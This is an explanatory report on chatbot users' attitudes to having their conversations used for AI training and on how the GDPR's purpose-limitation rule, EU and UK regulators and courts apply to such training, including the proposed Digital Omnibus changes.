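Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. They described ten things that might happen to a user's chats and asked how concerning each was. Training the company's models was the least concerning, with 73.9 percent of participants "not at all" or only slightly concerned and 9 percent choosing one of the two highest levels of concern. By comparison, 52 percent chose one of those two levels when a company sold insights from health chats to advertisers, and 59 percent did when predictions based on budgeting chats affected someone's credit score.

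These answers fit purpose limitation much better than the vignette experiment does, although the scenarios with the most worrying purposes also involved other companies and obvious harm. The low figure for training also needs careful interpretation. Thirty percent were highly concerned by a separate scenario that described much the same practice but included one of its consequences, that information used in training stays in the model even after the original is deleted. Malki and colleagues suspect that participants understood "training" as general app improvement. If so, many were accepting a vaguer and less harmful practice than the real one.

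In a German survey of 1,000 users of Meta's services, only 7 percent wanted the company to train AI on their personal data. The privacy campaign group noyb (2025) commissioned the survey from the Gallup Institute while preparing a possible legal action against Meta, and it concerned social media accounts, not chatbot conversations. The result is compatible with the finding that few users are alarmed by training, because not wanting something is different from worrying about it. A large group of users may not be very worried about training but would still say no if asked.

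The same survey suggests, however, that declaring a purpose does not reliably inform people of it. Only 40 percent of Instagram users remembered seeing Meta's notification in the app, and 39 percent of Facebook users remembered the email. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) found similar gaps among chatbot users in mid-2024. Of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly, 53.8 percent did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, and 76.5 percent were unsure whether they could opt out. Awareness was higher in Malki and colleagues' survey, where 75.8 percent had already heard of training on chats, but that survey began with an explanation of model training.

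### What people do with an opt-out

Only 7.1 percent of Malki and colleagues' participants had opted out of training. Fewer than a third knew that they could, and about three quarters of those who knew had not done so. In addition, 36 percent wrongly thought that opting out would remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10 percent wrongly thought that training would continue regardless. So participants who had not opted out had not necessarily agreed to training.

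Opt-outs do not seem to reassure people much either. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compared how different controls affected people's willingness to use chatbots for emotional conversations. The odds that people were willing were about 0.31 times as high with a training opt-out as with a button to delete the conversation. Only 14 percent of those shown the opt-out had used one in such conversations, and participants found it technically complex. Deletion is easier to understand, though it does not undo past training.

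Interviews suggest some of the reasons behind these choices, and not all of them concern privacy. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) said OpenAI should not train on their data "because I paid for my ChatGPT". This user was in effect stating a transmission principle, that customers who pay with money should not also have to provide training data. Another user, who liked to test the chatbot with "all kinds of wild things", wanted to keep those chats out of training for the good of the model.

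Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, asked ten computer science students to think aloud while using an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and searching contracts. The documents contained invented personal details that the students were to treat as real, and the researchers did not reveal their interest in privacy until afterwards. In the first session, eight students showed no sign of considering privacy, and none of the ten looked for the option to keep their conversations out of training.

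In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain sensitive details. It offered to disguise the details and provided a shortcut to the opt-out. Four students now opted out of training, five left it on, and the tenth barely used the chatbot. One of the four trusted the company's promise, but another doubted that opting out would prevent every unwanted use. One student who left training on had already removed most of the sensitive details. Another said "I would opt out of this", but left training on after reading the description, which was modelled on ChatGPT's and emphasised the benefits of sharing.

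The experiment had only ten participants, all computer science students, so it can't show how many people would opt out if they noticed the choice. But it does show how much the answer depends on presentation, since the same students ignored the setting until it was put in front of them and then disagreed with one another about it.

### Concern and disclosure

People who say they worry about privacy still tell chatbots a great deal. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone conversations, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 percent had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35 percent had discussed their finances and 27 percent had sought mental health support.

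Researchers call this mismatch the privacy paradox. One response is to trust behaviour over words, because people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, but leaving the diagnosis out of a letter to an employer makes the letter worse. On this view, people who keep sharing such details show how much they value their privacy.

That is reasonable evidence about the value of the help, but poor evidence about reuse. The woman with epilepsy could not accept the help and refuse the training unless she knew about the setting. When Malki and colleagues told participants to assume that the information was relevant to their task, 79 percent were at least slightly willing to share their health history with a chatbot. About half of the same participants were highly concerned about a company selling insights from such chats to advertisers. These views are compatible, because one concerns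 getting help and the other concerns what happens afterwards. Some people also disclose out of resignation, like the participant who said that "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

Stated attitudes are imperfect evidence of norms because they vary with wording and people may not recognise their own disclosures. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not think of it as sharing sensitive information. Attitudes are also a poor guide to individual choices. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave language models the backgrounds, experience and stated attitudes of 1,000 participants from five studies, including Tran and colleagues', and had the models predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4 percent of the time, even though the researchers accepted any prediction within 15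 points on 100-point scales. Stated attitudes were often not the most useful information to give it. A provider would do better to ask a particular user whether they would accept training on their conversations than to predict the answer.

The students' reasoning during the tasks may be the most direct evidence of a norm about purpose. Eight of the ten decided what to disclose partly by whether the chatbot needed it. One removed every detail the panel flagged in a housing contract because none of it was relevant to the question. After opting out of training and turning off the chatbot's memory, the student who trusted the company's promise stopped disguising details altogether because he believed the company would use them for fewer purposes.

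## What the GDPR's purpose rule requires

In the European Union, a promise like the one that student trusted has legal force. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids uses incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data the controller. For the epilepsy letter, the controller is the chatbot's provider.

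A new purpose can differ from the original one and still be compatible with it. The fullest official guidance on this is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, which was the EU's advisory body on data protection until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. The opinion interprets an older directive, but the GDPR kept the wording of that directive's purpose rule almost unchanged.

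One of its examples is a shop that delivers a weekly box of vegetables. The shop can use a customer's address for each delivery without further assessment. If it wants to send her personalised offers for dairy products, or give her purchase history to a new butcher nearby, it has to assess whether each use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and the answers may differ. Secretly giving bigger discounts to people with Windows computers than to people with Apple ones is an obvious problem.

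### How specific a purpose must be

A company could defeat the rule by declaring a purpose so broad that nothing falls outside it. The Working Party therefore asked for enough detail to determine which kinds of processing a purpose includes. It listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as purposes that usually fail this standard without more detail. Google's stated purpose "Develop new services" looks at least as vague. A purpose such as "to find and correct errors in the letters our chatbot drafts" would probably pass.

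The Working Party warned that a long, legalistic notice may consist of disclaimers and tell users very little. A company may group related operations under one overall purpose, but it may not use a broad purpose to justify activities only remotely connected to that purpose.

If a company's stated purposes are unclear or don't match what it does, the Working Party would have regulators reconstruct the real purposes from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. It added that careful drafting by the company's lawyers cannot legitimise processing if the notice is misleading or its terms are unfair. On this reading, the rule is closer to contextual integrity than its wording suggests, because a company cannot change people's expectations merely by editing its privacy notice.

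### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) tells a controller how to assess a new purpose. The test is unnecessary if the person has consented to the new use, or if a suitable EU or national law provides for it. Otherwise the controller must consider at least five factors:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
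- the nature of the data, especially whether they include special categories such as health data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes).

The GDPR does not assign weights to the factors. The Working Party thought that a good result on one could sometimes make up for a poor result on another, so strong safeguards might justify a use only loosely linked to the original purpose. This makes the test adaptable but its results hard to predict, and the company that wants to use the data applies it first.

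The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained the factors in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), which arose from a dispute in Hungary. Digi sold internet and television subscriptions. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the copy. In September 2019, an "ethical hacker" who had gained access to data on about 322,000 people sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi deleted the database and reported the breach, and the Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000.

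Digi argued that the copy served the original purpose because it kept subscriber data accessible while engineers corrected the errors. The authority said that testing was a separate purpose. The CJEU assessed the copy as a tool for testing and correcting errors. It found a specific link with the subscription contracts, since errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers had paid for, and it found that customers could expect such a use. It saw nothing in the file to suggest that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Hungarian court to verify this. The Court said that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

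A chatbot provider can cite *Digi* when it uses stored chats to repair a fault, but the case is weaker support for training on them. Digi used its customers' records to repair the system that served those customers, and it could delete the copy afterwards. A provider that trains shared weights on chats changes a product that other people use for other purposes, and the weights contain no separate copy that it could delete.

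### Legal basis, data minimisation and storage limitation

Digi fared better under the purpose limitation principle than under the storage limitation principle. It had no reason to keep the test database once it had finished the tests and corrections, and the CJEU considered it irrelevant that the company had forgotten to delete it. The GDPR's principles apply cumulatively, so a controller that respects one can still breach another.

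Storage limitation restricts how long a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people. Data minimisation restricts the data it may process to what is necessary for the purpose. Even if a provider may use the letter to improve its drafting, it has no obvious need for the employer's name. How much data is necessary, and for how long, depends on the purpose, so a vague purpose weakens both principles too.

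A legal basis is the ground that permits processing. Article 6(1) lists six, including consent and the performance of a contract. Legitimate interest matters most for AI training. It allows processing without consent if people's interests and rights do not outweigh the controller's interest. The Working Party insisted that a new legal basis alone cannot make an incompatible use lawful. A provider might therefore have a commercial interest in selling advertisements based on the letter and still breach the purpose rule.

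It is less clear whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis. Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, states that a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. A provider might therefore argue that its contract to draft letters also covers compatible training. But the CJEU repeated in *Digi* that any processing must satisfy Article 6, and the Working Party wanted a legal basis at every stage. A cautious provider would identify a legal basis for the training itself.

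### The test applied to the letter

Suppose the provider's notice mentioned only answering users' requests, and the provider now wants to reuse the epilepsy letter. The five factors might apply as follows.

| Factor | Fixing faults in letter drafting | Training a general model | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Close, since faults harm the service she asked for | Partial, since letters may improve but so may thousands of unrelated tasks | Almost none |
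| Context | People expect a provider to repair its service | She wrote in confidence and may not expect to shape everyone's model | She wanted help with her employer |
| Nature of data | Health data | Health data | Health data |
| Consequences | Minor, if few staff see the letter | Uncertain, since the model may retain details and strangers will use it | Advertisers could exploit or expose her illness |
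| Safeguards | Remove names, restrict access, delete the copy afterwards | Filter the text, offer an opt-out, limit memorisation | Pseudonyms help little, because the advertisement has to reach her |
| Likely result | Compatible | Doubtful | Incompatible |

The middle column is contested. The provider would argue that users want better models, that one letter has a tiny effect, and that filtering removes most of the risk. But the Working Party held that uncertain consequences count against compatibility, as does the availability of a less harmful way to reach the same goal. Here the provider could instead train on letters from volunteers. The Working Party also thought that services holding very personal material, such as email and diaries, can create expectations of stricter confidentiality, and few services fit that description better than a chatbot. The provider also can't assume that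 users expect training, since more than half of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's UK survey did not know that their data could be used for it.

The result changes if the provider declared training as a purpose from the start, as the large developers now do. The CJEU held that compatibility must be assessed only when the new purpose differs from the original one. The five-factor test therefore does not apply to such a provider, and the remaining questions are whether its declaration was specific enough and whether it has a legal basis. The test still applies to older data, such as chats collected before a company added training to its notice.

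Article 9 adds a further restriction on health data. It prohibits the processing of special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but legitimate interest is not. Another exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, but a private chat is unlikely to qualify.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) points to a CJEU ruling against Meta under which Article 9's prohibition can cover ordinary data too. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Chat logs seem a good example, because people mention illnesses while asking about other things. Article 9 may therefore matter more than the purpose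 rule for the letter. Even fixing a drafting fault, which passes the compatibility test, would require explicit consent, another exception, or reliable removal of the diagnosis.

### How regulators apply the rule to AI

The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, wrote *Opinion 28/2024* at the Irish authority's request. It left the compatibility test out of its analysis, noting only that the test may be relevant to AI models and that authorities should assess whether it applies. So there is no EU-wide opinion on whether training is compatible with the purpose of answering a user's questions, which is the central question for deployed chatbots.

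The EDPB discussed how specific a purpose must be when a developer does not yet know every use of its model. It expects "a certain degree of detail", which may include the type of model, its expected functions and whatever the developer already knows about its deployment, such as whether the developer will sell the model or use it internally, and whether the aim is research or commerce. The Working Party's standard sounds harder to meet than this. For example, "a language model for a commercial chatbot that drafts, translates and answers questions" describes a product quite well but excludes very few uses.

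Legitimate interest provides a second check. The EDPB's version has three steps:

1. The controller must have an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim. If a developer could reach it with a model that uses no personal data, it may not use them.
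3. People's interests, rights and freedoms must not override the controller's interest.

Much of the third step concerns what people reasonably expect, and the EDPB does not accept a line in a privacy policy as proof that they expect training. It suggests asking whether users knew they were providing data so that the model could adjust to them, and whether the data would affect only their own service or "modify the service provided to all customers". The second question corresponds to the technical difference between a memory store and shared weights. The EDPB also notes that the CJEU, in the Meta ruling, doubted whether "product improvement" could justify processing on such a scale when users could not reasonably expect it.

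A company can improve its position by taking measures beyond what the law requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to opt out, and replacing names and email addresses with invented ones.

The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR has the same purpose rule. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its position in February 2024 and later reviewed the 46 responses in *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*. The ICO treats developing a generative model and building an application on that model as different purposes. A developer that wants to reuse personal data for training must assess whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

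Developers and some law firms told the ICO that they could not be explicit about purposes when a model's later uses are open-ended. Civil society groups and the creative industries argued that this open-endedness makes "developing a model" too broad a purpose. Most respondents agreed that fine-tuning is more likely to comply, because its purpose is narrower and it involves less data. The ICO kept its position and said it would consider adding examples of sufficiently specific purposes to its guidance.

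Technology trade bodies objected that a rigid distinction between development and deployment doesn't fit models that learn continuously, since each feeds the other. They are right about the engineering, because a system that updates its weights from a user's next message answers her and trains on her message at almost the same time. But one event can serve two purposes, and a provider can still declare both and let her refuse one. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for reducing paperwork than for treating the two purposes as the same.

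The EDPB's most recent guidance is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation on 7 July. It confirms that developers who scrape personal data must comply with purpose limitation, and says they should define precise collection criteria so that they gather only what the intended purpose requires. The draft does not cover an organisation's own data, so it does not settle how a provider may use its chats. It is somewhat more lenient on health data than the Meta ruling. It suggests that an older CJEU judgment on search engines may help a scraper that collects sensitive data incidentally, provided that the scraper takes measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data. A chatbot provider would struggle to argue that it collects health data only incidentally when people regularly ask its product for medical advice.

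### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, the purpose rule governs the training but not what anybody later does with the model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that weights contain no personal data.

In *Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB rejected the general claim that models trained on personal data are anonymous. It reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though no record of them exists there, because someone may still be able to extract them. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that someone will extract their personal data from the model or obtain them through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably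 likely to use. Some models are not anonymous by design, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download and attack. Authorities should look at how the developer selected and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood known attacks. Withstanding those attacks doesn't show that the model would withstand others. If the developer can't document effective measures, an authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

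The standard is demanding, since the risk must be "insignificant" for the letter writer as well as for the average user. But she has less protection once a model meets it. The EDPB considered a developer that trains a model unlawfully, makes it anonymous and then deploys it. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not make its operation unlawful. Authorities can still respond to the unlawful training by fining the developer or ordering it to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate.

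### The dispute over the rule

Some legal scholars think no interpretation can make the rule fit modern data analysis. Tal Zarsky argued in 2017 that the GDPR is incompatible with big data. Analysts look for patterns that nobody had in mind when the data were collected, so any purpose they announced beforehand would be meaningless. In 2016, Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins proposed dropping purpose as a separate test and instead requiring controllers to show a legitimate interest at every stage, from collection to destruction.

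Language models have made Zarsky's argument stronger. A company that analyses shopping records can at least describe the analysis, but a company that trains a general model cannot fully list the abilities it is trying to produce. Moerel and Prins are also right that it is odd to give the original purpose so much weight, since under contextual integrity a use can be acceptable without having been declared, and declaring it does not make it acceptable.

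Their alternative would still require a purpose, because nobody can weigh a company's interest against the letter writer's rights without knowing what the company wants to do. The EDPB therefore requires the interest to be stated precisely, and observes that a more precise interest makes the benefits and risks easier to compare. But the company would no longer be tied to its original reason for collecting the letter. It could later present a new interest, and the woman's expectations when she wrote the letter would be only one consideration in an assessment that the company itself makes first.

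Michèle Finck and Asia Biega defended the rule in 2021 by arguing that data-driven systems could work with much less data than they use, and that many of the obstacles to compliance come from unclear guidance and weak incentives. This is a good answer to companies that call the rule technically impossible, but it defends data minimisation better than purpose limitation, because a system that uses less data may still use it for an undeclared purpose. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) reply more directly that the GDPR permits new purposes under narrow conditions, chiefly through the compatibility test, rather than rigidly prohibiting them. Whether that is enough for Zarsky's analysts depends on how generously regulators apply the test's five factors to training, which the EDPB has not yet clarified.

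Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier proposed in 2024 to extend purpose limitation from data to trained models, so that whoever trains a model must state its purpose and may use it only for that. They worry that researchers could build a model from patients' data for medical ends and an insurer could later use it to estimate applicants' risks. This could harm the applicants even if the training data is anonymous and the patients are unharmed.

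Their proposal would close the gap left by the EDPB's treatment of anonymous models. If an employer used an improved chatbot to guess from staff emails who has a chronic illness, the limit would apply even if the weights retained nothing about the letter writer. The current GDPR would still govern the employer's own processing of those emails, but it would not necessarily hold the developer to the purpose of the training.

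"Predicting the course of a disease" is a usable purpose for a medical model, but a general chatbot has no purpose that narrow. For general models, prohibiting certain uses, such as inferring employees' illnesses, would be more practical than listing every permitted use. Even a prohibition would be hard to enforce once a developer has released the weights for anyone to download.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

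The EU may soon settle part of this dispute by legislation. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One half amends the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The AI Act half has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The GDPR half is still a proposal.

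The Commission wanted a new Article 88c in the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in February, provided it came with safeguards. A draft of 15 April showed that the member states opposed it. Accounts of the next draft, dated 21 May, conflict. Truth on the Market wrote that it deleted the legitimate-interest basis for AI, while *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported new language suggesting that AI may rely on it. Both accounts could be true if the drafters removed the article and made the point elsewhere in the text.

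The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position restores the article, now numbered 88bis. According to KIberblick, it would let a company process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without asking for consent. Rudl (2026) adds in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep their right to object. The position also keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

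The privacy group noyb attacked the agreement two days later. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder, Max Schrems, calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group's main objections are:

- The text assumes that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, when the company should have to show it.
- It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data from chats and social media that are decades old.
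- The safeguards it mentions, a right to object in specific cases and a duty to organise compliance, already apply to any processing.
- The Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

The Irish minister Helen McEntee, by contrast, said the agreement would maintain high standards for data privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

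Whether the first objection holds depends on how courts would read the article. Article 6(1)(f) contains its own balancing test, so a provision that refers to it could just confirm what many companies already do, subject to the same balance. If courts read the article to mean that legislators had already done the balancing, noyb would be largely right. noyb is also right that the safeguards are mostly existing law. Its description of the politics is less reliable. It says that Germany supported the text, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia, partly because it wanted an impact assessment first.

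Article 88bis, as these accounts describe it, concerns the legal basis and not the purpose rule. A provider must satisfy both, so one that collected the letter only to draft it would still have to show that training was compatible with that purpose. In practice the article would probably weaken that requirement. People's expectations are part of the compatibility test, and a company can more easily argue that people should expect AI development once the law names it as a legitimate interest. Even the Commission's original 2012 draft of the GDPR, which would have let companies reuse data for incompatible purposes if they had a new legal basis, excluded legitimate interest as that basis. The Working Party warned that the exception would erode the purpose rule and asked instead for a list of factors for judging compatibility. The final GDPR adopted a similar list.

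A less conspicuous change, to the rule on research and statistics, could matter more. The GDPR already presumes that reusing data for scientific research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. An early draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have stated explicitly that such reuse needs no compatibility test under Article 6(4). Training a model is a statistical process, and companies call much of it research. The Working Party accepted that statistical purposes can be commercial, but it said the presumption was not a general permission and wanted safeguards strong enough to prevent the data from supporting decisions about particular people. If the final law dropped the test for research and statistics without defining them narrowly, a provider could avoid the test's five factors by labelling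 its training as one or the other.

The letter would still contain a diagnosis, and Article 88bis would not by itself lift the prohibition in Article 9. The Commission proposed a separate exception for special categories of data, and the Council of the EU put it to the member states in a discussion paper, alongside Article 88c. All of this is still open to negotiation between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. The Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. Its political camps were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

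## How the GDPR's purpose rule has been enforced

While the EU negotiates these changes, its data protection authorities already influence what companies train on, often through private talks. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages. The DPC supervises many of the largest developers because the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule gives the lead role to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment.

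### Private messages and AI agents

The plans involved AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, such as answering email or booking a restaurant. Users connect the agents to their email or messaging accounts, and the companies had intended to train on data extracted from these accounts through the agents. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says it does not comply with the GDPR. The companies have committed not to do it, and the DPC says it will take further action if necessary.

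The DPC was especially concerned about people who never use the agent. Suppose the woman with epilepsy asks an agent to email her letter and deal with the reply. Her manager replies that a colleague could swap shifts with her because he is going through a divorce. The agent's provider now has information about the colleague, who may not know that the agent exists. The provider may have told the woman that training is one of its purposes, but it hasn't told the colleague why it is processing his information.

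The DPC did not name the companies or publish their commitments. It also cited no article of the GDPR, though several could support its conclusion. It could argue under purpose limitation that people write messages for the recipient to read, and that training a model on them is incompatible with that purpose. It could also find that the rights of non-users outweigh the companies' legitimate interest, or that the companies had failed to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else. If the only fault was poor information, a company might revive its plan with better notices, but better notices would not make an incompatible purpose compatible.

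The scope of the objection is also unclear. The DPC gave email and direct messaging as examples of private communications, so a letter typed straight into a chatbot may fall outside the commitments. The DPC also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which suggests that it expects some training on user data to continue. It was more cautious about health data and other special categories, which companies may not train on "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have promised not to train on such data, but the talks continue.

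### Italy's fines

The Italian authority, the Garante, has relied more on formal orders. In March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, shortly after a fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, criticised the order as rushed and thinly reasoned, and argued that it overlooked the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR.

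ChatGPT returned to Italy about a month later. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training. The Garante had also told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and to choose either consent or legitimate interest. The Garante dealt with the reuse of chats directly, but as a question of legal basis rather than purpose.

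In November 2024 the Italian Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Garante later removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision.

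The annulment concerned jurisdiction. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the investigation began, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante reached its decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, according to whom the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Three years of proceedings therefore ended without a judgment on whether a provider may train on its users' chats. Their most lasting result may be the opt-out, which OpenAI still offers.

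The Garante also acted against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that many people treat as a friend or partner. It blocked the service in Italy in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for failing to identify a legal basis for its processing, inform users adequately or check their ages. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, so the fine did not settle whether a company may learn from users' intimate conversations.

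A third fine, of €158,000, was imposed in July 2026 on Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing service Character.AI. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026) reported failings in how the company informed users and protected minors, and delays in assessing the risks and appointing an EU representative. The announced grounds for the three fines did not include purpose limitation.

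### Public posts and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, used its European users' public posts to train its Grok models between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Users could opt out, but X had apparently turned the setting on by default for public accounts. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to intervene, citing "significant concerns" about fundamental rights. The DPC had never used this power before, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*.

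X promised on 8 August to stop using the posts. It later made the promise permanent, and the DPC ended its action, as Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reported. X also agreed to delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The reported terms covered stored data and future training but not versions of Grok already trained on the posts. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

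The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance on AI training, but the resulting *Opinion 28/2024* did not settle whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists purpose limitation among the provisions under examination, along with lawfulness and transparency. The DPC was still gathering information at the end of 2025. This is the only AI training case described here in which an authority has publicly named purpose limitation as an issue. A decision could establish whether posting publicly on a social network counts as supplying training data. Chatbot users would have a stronger case against the use of their data for training because their conversations are private.

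### Meta and the Cologne court

Meta planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, but paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request. Meta resubmitted the plan in February 2025 with several changes that the DPC had recommended. It notified all users, gave them more time to object, simplified the objection form and explained how to make old posts private. It also improved its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's outputs.

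Most of these changes depend on users noticing them. In the German survey that noyb commissioned, most users did not remember Meta's notices, so the simpler form could help them only if they heard about it some other way.

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. On 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to begin, the court refused. It decided mainly on legitimate interest, finding that Meta had a legitimate aim, that no less intrusive method would have worked as well, and that Meta's safeguards sufficiently reduced the effect on users. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a preliminary assessment of the facts and the law.

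The case could have been a good test of purpose limitation, because people wrote many of the posts for friends or followers years before Meta announced its plans. The Article 29 Working Party held that a legal basis alone cannot make an incompatible use lawful. If that is right, a court that concentrates on the balance of interests can leave the question of compatibility largely unresolved.

The Cologne court also noted that its assessment matched that of the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had not moved to stop Meta. This gives the DPC's inaction more weight than the DPC does. The DPC states in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training. It required Meta to report on its safeguards after completing a training run with European data, and kept open the option of further action.

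### Changes agreed in private

LinkedIn went through a similar process after telling the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to start training its own generative models on European members' data that November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they came from. It also improved its notices, strengthened the measures that keep members under 18 out of training, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC again withheld approval but saw no need for further intervention at that point. It required LinkedIn to report on the safeguards within five months of starting the processing.

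The DPC's 2025 review of ChatGPT Agent led to smaller changes. The regulator examined OpenAI's risk assessment, watched a technical demonstration and asked for clearer information. OpenAI revised its help pages and added a notice telling users to monitor the agent. The DPC's account of that review concerns transparency and security, but by December 2026 it was objecting to how companies planned to use the data that agents access.

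These cases are part of a large body of supervisory work. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and TikTok over about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A deputy commissioner told a conference that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with data controllers, and that 79 percent of that work concerned generative AI (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

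That report appeared in September 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that influences products before launch. Its observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decision-making, but none for purpose limitation. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72 percent of the supervision team's decisions. "Decisions" here presumably means sets of recommendations, since supervision does not normally end in a formal ruling.

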